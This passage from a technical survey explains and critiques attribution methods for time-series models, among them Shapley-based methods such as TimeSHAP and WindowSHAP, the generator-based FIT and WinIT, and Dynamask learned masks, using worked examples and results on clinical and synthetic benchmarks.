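A wider window only partly fixes this, because it can reveal redundancy only between steps close enough to fit inside it. Moving a two-step window along the series gives 0 for steps 1 and 2, 0 for steps 2 and 3, and 0.5 for steps 3 and 4. Removing steps 1 and 4 together also halves the output, but no two-step window contains both, so step 1 still gets no credit.

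In hospital data, carrying a lactate result forward copies it into later time steps. Removing one copy leaves the others, so every copy may score close to zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this by measuring a reading's effect when different sets of the other readings are present. If the readings are restored one at a time, the credit each one gets depends on the order, as the comparison with integrated gradients showed for time order and reverse order. A reading's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

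With a zero baseline, step 2 never changes the score in the four-step example. That leaves six orders for the other three.

| Order of restoring | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are therefore (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5). Single-step occlusion looks only at what happens when a reading comes last, and by then the score has already reached its cap. In general, if $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values, the Shapley value of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

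$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the baseline and on the input, so Shapley values satisfy completeness.

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ time steps requires a model output for each of the $2^n$ subsets of steps. Four steps require 16 outputs. Forty-eight hourly steps require about 280 trillion, which would take nearly nine years at a million model calls per second. Even then, each score covers a whole time step, with no separate scores for its features.

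In practice, one samples some of the orders, each of which takes $n + 1$ model calls. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) pair every sampled order with its reverse, and note that one pair gives the exact answer if no interaction involves more than two inputs. The four-step example meets this condition, so averaging just the first and last orders in its table gives the exact result.

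Zhao and colleagues also tested redundancy directly, on a forecasting model. Two features were noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98, and the scores measured how much each input reduced the forecast error. Removing cells one at a time attributed to the pair about 50% of the accuracy lost when both were removed, while Shapley values for individual cells attributed 104%.

However, that figure depends on the choice of units. When the same group treated each feature's whole history as one unit and computed the Shapley values exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value, split unevenly between the copies. Completeness fixes the total over all inputs but not the share of any one pair. Removing an entire history while its near-copy remains also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data.

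Shapley values are not always worth the extra computation. On Le Nguyen and Ifrim's sine-wave task, ablating ten equal segments did about as well as sampling Shapley values for the same segments (F1 scores of 0.740 and 0.742) and took a twentieth of the time. This is to be expected, since the model adds two frequencies and neither can fully substitute for the other. On five real data sets, ablation did slightly better on average in a test that replaced the highest-ranked values with zeros.

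The values that replace deleted cells during testing can decide which method wins. In 27 runs on real forecasting data, Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of importance. When they replaced deleted cells with the mean, the Shapley order beat the one-at-a-time order in 26 runs. When they instead predicted the missing values from the remaining ones, the Shapley order won in only 11. They also used mean replacement to compute the Shapley values, so part of the advantage in the first test may come from using the same replacement.

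### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts Shapley values to recurrent classifiers. It gives separate scores to events (whole time steps), features (whole rows of the input) and individual cells. To score events, it draws a vector $z$ of ones and zeros, one entry per event, and builds the altered input

$$h_X(z) = X\,\text{diag}(z) + B\,\big(I - \text{diag}(z)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and every column of $B$ holds the features' average values. Events with a 1 keep their real values, and average values replace the rest. To score features, TimeSHAP multiplies by the diagonal matrices from the left, which replaces rows instead of columns. It scores cells where high-scoring events and high-scoring features intersect.

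It estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of altered inputs and fits a linear function $w_0 + \sum_n w_n z_n$ to the outputs. With suitable weights on the samples, each $w_n$ estimates the Shapley value of event $n$.

Long sequences would need too many samples, so TimeSHAP first prunes old events. It divides the sequence into a recent block and an older block and computes the Shapley value of each exactly. It moves the boundary back in time until the older block's value falls below a chosen tolerance. TimeSHAP then treats the older block as a single input. In the four-step example, steps 1 to 3 together score 0.5 and steps 1 and 2 together score 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.3 would merge steps 1 and 2.

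The experiments applied the method to a bank's model for detecting account takeovers. Pruning cut the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14. Fourteen events and one block of older events have 32,768 subsets, compared with more than $10^{41}$ for 138 events. The relative standard deviation of the scores over repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, which still leaves a spread about as large as the scores. In cases flagged as fraud, the latest event contributed 41% of the model's score on average, so the model also relied heavily on earlier events.

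Nayebi and colleagues criticise TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest steps matter least. That seems a little unfair, because the method measures the effect of the older block before merging it. If an early event has a large effect, TimeSHAP keeps it out of the merged block, and the main consequence is that pruning saves little time. A more serious weakness is that opposite effects within a block can cancel. If one old event raises the classifier's score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the block's measured effect is about zero and TimeSHAP merges them, although both matter.

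*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to per-step predictions in intensive care. The extended method explains each prediction using all steps up to that point, so a stay with 48 predictions needs 48 explanations.

### Windows and segments

Another way to reduce computation is to treat a run of time steps as one input. WindowSHAP does this separately for each feature and has three forms. The stationary form divides the series into windows of equal length. The sliding form compares the steps inside a moving window with those outside it. The dynamic form starts with the whole series as one window and keeps halving any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number of windows.

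Nayebi and colleagues tested Shapley values over time windows on three clinical models. For the largest input, with 62 variables over 120 hours, running KernelSHAP on individual cells (one variable at one hour) took 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory. Merging every ten hours of each variable into one window cut the processing time by 80%. This still leaves 744 windows, far too many for an exact calculation, so sampling remains necessary.

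The quality of the explanations improved less consistently. On data recorded from brain-injury patients every ten seconds, altering the steps that WindowSHAP ranked highest raised the model's loss more than twice as much as altering those ranked highest by the earlier methods. On the same patients' hourly records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did about equally well, and on MIMIC-III KernelSHAP was slightly better in one of the two tests. WindowSHAP's results also benefited from a search over window lengths and thresholds, while KernelSHAP had no settings to tune.

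Le Nguyen and Ifrim's TSHAP makes the sliding form cheaper. With only two inputs, the window $w$ and the rest of the series $\bar w$, the exact Shapley value is

$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{w, \bar w\}) - v(\{\bar w\}) + v(\{w\}) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

This formula averages the effect of removing the window from the full series and the effect of adding it to an empty one. With one-step windows it again gives (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5) in the four-step example. But each window's value is an exact Shapley value only when the window and the rest of the series are treated as two inputs. If the cap were 0.5, any one of readings 1, 3 and 4 would reach it alone, and their true Shapley values would be 0.167 each. The formula would give each of them 0.25, a total of 0.75, although the output is only 0.5.

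*ShaTS* (2025) can group the data by sensor, which keeps the number of scores for one industrial system at 44, however long the series is. But these scores don't show when anything happened.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups inputs across both features and time. The method first uses the training data to find groups of features that vary together. For each group, it then cuts the series being explained at points where the distribution of values changes. Each input to the Shapley calculation is one group of features over one segment, such as three motion sensors between steps 40 and 70. This reduces the number of inputs from 1,152 to about 36 on an activity-recognition task and from 12,000 to about 32 on heart recordings.

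The table gives their results on these two classification tasks and on artificial data. The deletion score measures how much the loss rises as the highest-ranked cells are replaced with the mean. Overlap is the number of cells in both the explanation and the planted signal, divided by the number in either.

| Method and unit | Deletion, activity | Deletion, heart | Overlap, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
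| KernelSHAP, single cells | 0.523 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| TimeSHAP, time steps | 2.294 | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| WindowSHAP, fixed windows | 1.912 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 3.089 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| SequenceSHAP, segments shared by all features | 3.453 | 0.132 | 0.324 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 0.171 | 0.403 |

GroupSegment-SHAP also led on two forecasting tasks. The very low scores for single cells may be due more to sampling than to the size of the units. On one forecasting task, KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds per series and GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.473 at the same nominal budget, which suggests that KernelSHAP made far fewer model calls even though it had many more inputs to score.

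Kim and Park caution that the artificial test may favour their method, because they built the planted signals out of feature groups and time segments. A test by Zhao and colleagues supports this concern. They planted one feature's signal around step 9 of a 24-step series and another's around step 17. GroupSegment-SHAP placed the centres at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order, whereas Shapley values for single cells gave 9.4 and 16.4. A flat map would also give 11.5, the middle of the series. The artificial readings had the same distribution throughout, so GroupSegment-SHAP had no change points at which to cut the series.

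### How long a segment should be

Segments that are too short miss joint effects. If heart rate rises for twenty hours and each hour gives the classifier the same evidence, occluding one hour barely changes the output, and Shapley values divide the credit into twenty small scores that are hard to tell from sampling noise.

Segments that are too long hide which steps matter. Dividing the four-step example into steps 1–2 and steps 3–4 gives Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.75, which are correct totals. Spreading each total evenly over its steps gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375). Step 2 has a positive score although it contributed nothing, and step 4 no longer scores higher than step 3. TSHAP has the same problem on the sine-wave data, where it found 97.5% of the relevant steps but only 48.6% of the steps it highlighted were relevant. A second version, which merges high-scoring windows into regions,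 raised that precision to 95.2% but found only 78.0% of the relevant steps.

Long segments can also hide opposite effects. Nayebi and colleagues see cancellation within a window as a benefit because it removes pairs of scores they consider insignificant. But a model that responds to changes in heart rate may subtract one hour's value from the next, and the two opposite scores are then the evidence that it uses the change. Dynamic WindowSHAP would never split such a window if its total stayed below the threshold.

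Exact segment boundaries seem less important. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to segment a series on five data sets with four classifiers. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those from methods that search for change points. Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method, although most of their published comparisons vary the method. Kim and Park found a modest benefit from change points on one forecasting task, where replacing them with the same number of fixed windows lowered the deletion score from 25.86 to 23.25. Removing the feature groups lowered it further, to 18.15. Changing the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 steps moved the score by less than 10%.

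If segments differ in length, each segment's score should be divided by its number of time steps. Otherwise, every hour in a 20-hour segment with a score of 0.4 would be scored 0.4 and outrank the hours in a two-hour segment with a score of 0.2, although the shorter segment contributes five times as much per hour. WindowSHAP already made this correction, and Papadeas and colleagues found that it helped most where segment lengths were very uneven.

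## Replacing observations with plausible values: FIT and WinIT

Occlusion with a fixed value, such as the training mean, can create off-distribution inputs. One way to avoid this is to train a second model, called a generator, to produce values that a patient with the same history might plausibly have had. Tonekaboni and colleagues do this in Feature Importance in Time (FIT). FIT is for models that make a prediction at each time step, and it explains why the prediction has changed since the previous step rather than why it is high or low.

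### How FIT scores an observation

FIT measures changes in the prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a probability distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if $Q$ gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the result. FIT always uses the model's full current prediction as $P$.

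Let $S$ be a set of features and $x_{S,t}$ their readings at step $t$. The score is

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \text{KL}\big(p(y|X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{1:t-1})\big) - \text{KL}\big(p(y|X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

The first term is the shift in the prediction since the previous step. The second is the part of the shift that remains unexplained when the model receives the past and the readings in $S$ but no other readings from step $t$.

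The network cannot run with readings missing, so FIT estimates that last prediction as follows:

1. Train the generator on the same series as the classifier, without labels. Given the past, it predicts the next column as a Gaussian distribution with a full covariance matrix, which represents how the features vary together.
2. Run the classifier on the series up to $t$ and up to $t-1$.
3. Keep the readings in $S$ and draw the other readings at step $t$ from the generator, given both the past and the readings in $S$.
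4. Run the classifier on several such draws, average its predictions and put the average into the formula.

On the hospital data, this took 353 seconds for 200 patients, compared with 126 seconds for integrated gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT.

### A worked example

Suppose that after hour 44 a model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of dying, and after hour 45 it gives 0.8. The shift is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.832$. The table shows the scores of four readings from hour 45.

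| Reading | Prediction from the past and this reading | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.806 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.1 | 1.363 | −0.531 |
| Lactate | 0.999 | 0.882 | −0.050 |

Blood pressure explains nearly the whole shift and temperature explains none of it. Heart rate alone would have moved the prediction in the opposite direction. The lactate result alone raises the risk, as the full set of readings does, but it overshoots so far that its score is slightly negative. The sign of a score therefore doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. A reading that lowers the risk can score positive, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is also a shift of 0.832.

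FIT adds a reading while the other current readings are unknown, whereas occlusion removes it while the others are known. If blood pressure and lactate each provide enough evidence for the new prediction, occlusion therefore gives both a score near zero, and FIT gives both nearly the full score. If the risk rises only when both are abnormal, FIT may give each of them very little. Scoring the pair as one set solves this, but someone has to choose the pair. Tonekaboni and colleagues present the ability to score sets as a main advantage of FIT, although they compare it with other methods only on single features.

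In the four-step example, suppose the model applies the sigmoid function to its hidden state at every step to get a probability. The probability is 0.5 before any reading, 0.98 after the first and 0.88 after each of the others. With only one feature, the reading accounts for the whole shift at each step, so the scores are (0.60, 0.13, 0, 0). The last two readings score zero because the probability stays the same, although it would have been 0.73 at either step without the new reading. The second reading is zero but gets a positive score because the old hidden state decayed.

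The credit for step 2 points to a flaw in the formula. The first term compares the current prediction with the previous one, but a prediction can change simply because the model has moved forward one step. Every feature at that step then gets a positive score, because sampled readings would have produced much the same change. This may be one reason Leung and colleagues found that FIT tends to mark many features at the same time step. Replacing the previous prediction in the first term with the average prediction when all current readings are sampled would remove the problem.

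### Spike, State and Switch-Feature

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared FIT with other methods on three artificial data sets. One of these methods was augmented feature occlusion, their own variant of occlusion, which replaces a reading with a random value of the same feature from the data. In their tests, ordinary occlusion draws the replacement from a uniform distribution.

In the Spike data, each of the three independent features has a 50% chance of receiving spikes at random times. The recurrent classifier learned the rule almost perfectly. The State data have two hidden states and the Switch-Feature data have three. In each state, a different feature determines the probability that the label is 1. The table gives the AUPRC that Tonekaboni and colleagues report for each method.

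| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Occlusion with uniform noise | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.038 | 0.043 |

Both kinds of occlusion beat FIT on Spike. This makes sense because a random value from the same feature almost always removes the spike, and the features are independent, so a generator has no correlations to preserve. FIT had the highest AUROC there, 0.968. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted cell scores higher than a randomly chosen other cell, and it hardly distinguishes good maps from mediocre ones when only one cell in 240 is correct. Leung and colleagues calculate that a map ranking the true spike fourth has an AUROC of 0.987 but an AUPRC of only 0.125.

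On the other two data sets, FIT's AUPRC is about four times that of the next-best method (State) and about three times (Switch-Feature). The importance of this lead depends on which cells count as correct.

### What the State test counts as correct

The ground truth for State marks the active feature only at the step where the hidden state changes, but the label at every step depends on the active feature's current value. If the second feature is active from step 40 to step 60, an accurate model needs its value at step 50 to predict the label at step 50. A map that highlights the feature for all twenty steps would correctly show what each prediction depended on, but the test would count nineteen of those cells as errors.

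The published settings for Switch-Feature allow an estimate of this penalty. The hidden state stays the same with probability 0.95 at each step, so it lasts 20 steps on average. A map that marked the active feature equally at every step would have a precision of about 1/20 and an AUPRC of about 0.05. Integrated gradients scored 0.045. Other maps could get the same score, but Tonekaboni and colleagues also observe that gradient and attention methods can find the right feature and "persist importance within the state". They treat this as a failure to identify the important time, which is correct if the map is meant to show what changed, but not if it is meant to show what the model relied on.

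FIT's scores are low too, perhaps because the active feature also varies within a state and so shifts the prediction at many other steps.

A later comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, supports this reading. They repeated both experiments but averaged precision and recall separately over all score thresholds. On State, integrated gradients had higher precision than FIT (0.93 compared with 0.45) but lower recall (0.34 compared with 0.59). On Switch-Feature, integrated gradients had almost twice the precision of FIT and about the same recall. They describe the correct cells as those that cause the label to change, but a precision of 0.93 is hard to reconcile with one correct cell per change, so they probably counted the active feature as correct throughout each state.

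The deletion test on State also needs care. Removing the cells that FIT ranked highest lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.71, compared with 0.504 for augmented occlusion and 0.043 for integrated gradients. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a drop of 0.71 would leave even a perfect classifier at 0.29, so the replacement values must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as withholding information. According to Leung and colleagues, the test holds the feature at its previous value for the rest of the series. If a map marks the moment of change, the test extends the old state's value over the whole new state. Marking a cell in the middle of the state has a smaller effect, so this test also favours moments of change.

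### The hospital tests

On MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues explained the mortality model and a second model that predicts treatments such as mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The table shows how much AUROC fell in both versions of their deletion test. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input, and Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

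| Method | Mortality, top 5% | Mortality, top 50 | Treatment, top 5% | Treatment, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Occlusion with uniform noise | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
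| Gradient SHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.072 |

FIT clearly leads only in the mortality test with 50 observations removed. With the top 5% removed, it matches DeepLIFT. In the treatment test with 50 observations removed, five of the six other methods do better than FIT, although the margins are about as large as the reported errors.

The choice of patients may explain part of this pattern. The test with 50 observations used mortality patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the 48 hours, and treatment patients with a high average probability of treatment, whether or not it changed. So FIT, which measures changes in the prediction, did best on patients chosen for large changes and fell behind on patients chosen for a high average probability.

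Tonekaboni and colleagues are cautious about clinical use. They call applying the method "currently unsafe without further testing on the deployment data".

### Effects that arrive later

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step, so it gives the reading no credit for a delayed effect. The prediction has not yet shifted when the reading arrives, and by the time it does, FIT treats the reading as part of the known past.

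A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tonekaboni and colleagues described a model that raises its prediction only if a feature equals 1 at two consecutive steps. The prediction shifts at the second step, so FIT attributes all the importance to the second reading, although the first was just as necessary. The reviewer added that delayed effects are common in medicine, where many drugs do little at first and much more later. In response, Tonekaboni and colleagues discussed the limitation in the final paper. They suggest grouping time steps into longer blocks and using a generator that covers several steps, but leave this to future work.

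Leung and colleagues address the problem with Windowed Feature Importance in Time, or WinIT. It scores the effect of a reading at time $a$ on the prediction at a later time $b$. Replacing that one reading is not enough, because later readings of the same feature often repeat its information. WinIT therefore first replaces the feature over the whole stretch from $a$ to $b$ and measures how far the prediction moves:

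$$i_a^b = \big\| p(y_b|X_{1:b}) - p(y_b|X_{1:b} \text{ without } x_{S,a}, \dots, x_{S,b}) \big\|_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. WinIT then subtracts the effect of replacing the stretch that starts one step later:

$$I(S, a, b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b$$

When $a = b$, there is nothing to subtract. The final score for time $a$ is the average of $I(S, a, b)$ over the $N$ predictions starting with the one at $a$.

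The subtraction isolates the step where the information first appears. If a spike at step 20 changes the prediction at step 22, replacing steps 19 to 22 and replacing steps 20 to 22 both remove the spike, so step 19 scores about zero. Replacing only steps 21 and 22 leaves the spike in place, so step 20 scores high.

WinIT should also help with the repeated laboratory results that make ordinary occlusion misleading. Suppose the hospital measures lactate at hour 6 and the data repeat the value until hour 12. If WinIT replaces hours 7 to 12, a good generator will reproduce the value from hour 6, so the prediction barely changes. If it replaces hours 6 to 12, the generator no longer has that value, so the prediction can change. WinIT therefore credits the prediction at hour 12 to hour 6, when the hospital took the measurement.

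In the four-step example, suppose the generator always returns zero and take the capped score at step 4 as the prediction. Replacing all four readings lowers the prediction by 1. Replacing readings 2 to 4, or only 3 and 4, lowers it by 0.5, and replacing only reading 4 has no effect. The scores are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the same as when the readings are restored one at a time from first to last. WinIT thus uses one of the many orders that Shapley values average over, and in this order early readings get the credit for evidence that later ones repeat.

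### The delayed-spike test

Leung and colleagues tested this on Delayed Spike, a version of the Spike data in which the label changes two steps after the first spike. They used a window of ten predictions and three samples from the generator. The table gives the AUPRC.

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
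| Occlusion with uniform noise | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |

A delay of only two steps makes FIT fail on this task. On average, it ranked the correct cell 168th out of 240, worse than the average of about 120th expected from a random ranking. The two occlusion methods also fail, presumably because they were used to measure only the effect on the prediction at the same step. Occlusion can measure effects on later predictions too. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do about as well with the delay as without it.

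Scores in the Spike column also vary widely between laboratories. Occlusion with uniform noise scored 0.894 for Tonekaboni and colleagues but 0.187 here, with a standard deviation of 0.332 across five training runs. DeepLIFT rose from 0.520 to 0.887. The classifiers and software differ, so small gaps on Spike are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The fall from 0.803 to 0.002 is far too large for these differences to explain.

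On State, WinIT scored only slightly higher than FIT. Dynamask, a learned-mask method, scored 0.278, higher than both. These figures all depend on the same definition of the correct cells as before.

WinIT also did better on the mortality task. Removing each patient's 50 highest-ranked observations lowered AUROC by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT, 0.066 for augmented occlusion and 0.020 for integrated gradients. This test removed observations by holding the feature constant until the end of the stay, which Leung and colleagues warn puts methods that favour recent hours at a disadvantage. WinIT also came first with two other ways of removing observations.

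The window has to be at least as long as the delay between an observation and its effect on the prediction. On Delayed Spike, the AUPRC rises until the window covers three predictions, enough for a delay of two steps, and then levels off. A window of ten hourly predictions would miss a drug that affects the prediction a day later. Lengthening the window increases computing time proportionally. It also dilutes brief effects, because a reading that affects only one of ten predictions gets a tenth of that effect as its score.

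WinIT scores can be negative but, as with FIT, the sign does not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Suppose one reading raises the risk by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3. Replacing both leaves the prediction unchanged, while replacing only the second changes it. The first reading therefore gets a negative score and the second a positive one.

### How much depends on the generator

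Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT with the generator replaced by either the previous value carried forward or the mean. Both replacements lowered the AUPRC from 0.15 to 0.03. The 0.15 matches their FIT result for Switch-Feature, where integrated gradients scored 0.045, so without a good generator, FIT's formula has no advantage over the older methods on that task.

The Gaussian generator fits some hospital data poorly. The same NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that many clinical variables take only two values, such as whether a patient is on a ventilator, and that a full covariance matrix is hard to estimate for many features. With 28 features, the matrix has 406 separate entries at each step, and with the 231 features of the circulatory-failure task it has 26,796. Laboratory results filled in by repetition also stay constant for hours and then jump, and no single Gaussian distribution describes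 both.

Even with a perfect generator, a feature that the model ignores can score highly. Suppose the model in the worked example uses only blood pressure, and a fast heart rate usually accompanies low blood pressure. Given a fast heart rate, the generator draws low blood pressures, and the average prediction might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Heart rate would then score 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.83. As Chen and colleagues found for Shapley values that respect correlations, such a score describes the data as well as the model. This is reasonable for finding out which measurement would have been informative, and Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest using FIT to choose which measurements to take. But it is misleading for somebody looking for faults in the model.

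WinIT avoids this error because its generator produces a value for the removed feature from past observations and leaves the other features at their real values. Replacing a feature that the model ignores therefore does not change the output. However, the resulting combination may be implausible, such as a calm pulse generated from the patient's earlier hours alongside a blood pressure that is actually collapsing.

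### What later comparisons found

Kim and colleagues adapted 14 methods, including FIT and WinIT, to explain the change between two predictions, which is close to what FIT was originally designed to explain. They report that integrated gradients typically did better than the newer methods. Plausible replacement values therefore don't guarantee a better explanation, even when the goal is to explain a change in prediction. *DeltaSHAP* also explains such changes, but its scores show both the size and the direction of each reading's effect, which FIT's scores do not.

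Liu and colleagues' results for FIT on MIMIC-III mortality were mixed. When they replaced the 20% of the data ranked most important with each feature's average over time, the model's accuracy was 0.996 with FIT's ranking and 0.988 with that of integrated gradients, so replacing the cells FIT chose did slightly less damage. FIT did better on the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Both differences are under one percentage point.

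Yadav and Subbian object that FIT's maps of intensive care data change abruptly although patients change gradually. They suspect that comparing predictions one step at a time exaggerates brief disturbances. But FIT scores shifts in the model's prediction, so its map should change abruptly when the prediction jumps, and a smooth map might hide the jump. Errors in a generator with 231 features could also make the map abrupt. Plotting the predictions beside the map would help to distinguish these explanations, since an isolated bright column with no jump in the prediction would suggest an error in the generator.

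*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tests FIT and WinIT on linear forecasting models with two readings, where the later reading depends on the earlier one. One model uses only the later reading, and both methods correctly give the earlier one a score of zero. They also give the earlier reading zero in a second model that adds it directly to the forecast, so they miss a real dependence. The paper recommends better conditional sampling, which might help WinIT, because WinIT should be able to detect an effect one step later if its window is long enough. Better sampling would not be enough for FIT, because its score at each step covers only the prediction made at that step.

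## Learned masks

Occlusion requires the user to choose in advance which cells to replace together. Learned-mask methods instead use an optimiser to search the whole grid for a small set of cells that accounts for the prediction. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), masking methods now dominate time-series explanation, and learned masks have been more successful than adaptations of LIME and Shapley values.

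A mask $M$ has the same shape as the input and contains values from 0 to 1. A cell with mask value 1 keeps its reading, a cell with 0 takes a replacement value from a grid $B$, and values in between mix the two:

$$\Phi(X, M) = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot B$$

The optimiser can use either of two objectives. In the preservation game, it hides as much of the input as possible while keeping the output the same, and in the deletion game, it hides as little as possible while changing the output.

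With zeros as replacements, the capped score in the four-step example becomes $\min(0.5m_1 + 0.5m_3 + m_4,\ 1)$. The preservation game can hide everything except step 4, so its mask is (0, 0, 0, 1). In the deletion game, hiding one step does not lower the score, as single-step occlusion showed, so the mask must hide step 4 and either step 1 or step 3. The two games therefore give different explanations of the same prediction, and the deletion game has two equally good masks.

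### Dynamask

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) adapted learned masks from image classification to time series. Its method, Dynamask, replaces a hidden reading with an average of the same feature at nearby times. The moving-average version averages over $W$ steps on each side, or only the preceding steps if the model is used for forecasting. The blur version weights nearby steps by a bell curve whose width is $\sigma_{\max}(1 - m_{d,t})$, so a lower mask value blurs the reading more.

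For a classifier, the preservation loss is the cross-entropy between the original prediction and the prediction on the altered series:

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) = -\sum_y p(y|X)\, \ln p\big(y|\Phi(X, M)\big)$$

Two penalties complete the objective. The area penalty sorts all the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a vector $r_a$, which consists of zeros followed by ones, with a fraction $a$ of ones. The smoothness penalty adds up the jumps in the mask from one time step to the next:

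$$\mathcal{L}_a(M) = \|\text{sort}(M) - r_a\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |m_{d,t+1} - m_{d,t}|$$

Dynamask minimises $\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$ by gradient descent. All mask values start at 0.5, and the optimiser typically takes 1,000 steps. During these steps $\lambda_a$ grows from 0.1 to about 100, so the early steps find cells that matter and the later steps push every value towards 0 or 1. The user either chooses the fraction $a$ or trains masks for several fractions and takes the smallest fraction that keeps the loss below a threshold.

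Local averages work well for a model that responds to sudden changes, but they remove very little of the signal that a model uses if it responds to a steady level. If a patient's heart rate stays at 130 for 48 hours, its moving average is also 130, so hiding the readings changes nothing. The four-step example has the same problem. With one neighbour on each side, hiding all four readings produces (2, 1.67, 0.67, 1), for which $h_4$ is again exactly 2, so an empty mask preserves even the linear score.

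### How the penalties shape the mask

Suppose we use zeros as replacements again and select half of the four steps, so $a = 0.5$. Four masks satisfy the area penalty exactly and preserve the capped score.

| Mask | Capped score | Sum of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Nothing in the model favors any of the four masks, so the smoothness penalty alone selects the last two steps. One of the four highlights step 2, which contributes nothing.

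Smoothing can also fill a gap between important steps. Preserving the linear score requires steps 1, 3 and 4, so with $a = 0.75$ the ideal mask is (1, 0, 1, 1). If step 2 has the mask value $v$, the area penalty is $\lambda_a v^2$ and the smoothness penalty is $2\lambda_c(1 - v)$. Their sum is lowest at $v = \lambda_c/\lambda_a$, or at 1 if that ratio is larger. The mask value for step 2 therefore depends only on the penalty weights. With enough smoothing, the map marks all four steps as important, even though the model gained nothing from step 2.

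The penalty counts two jumps for a highlighted block in the middle of a series, whatever its length, so it is ten times as large for ten isolated cells as for one ten-step block. It counts only one jump for a block that touches the start or end, which slightly favors highlighting the first and last hours.

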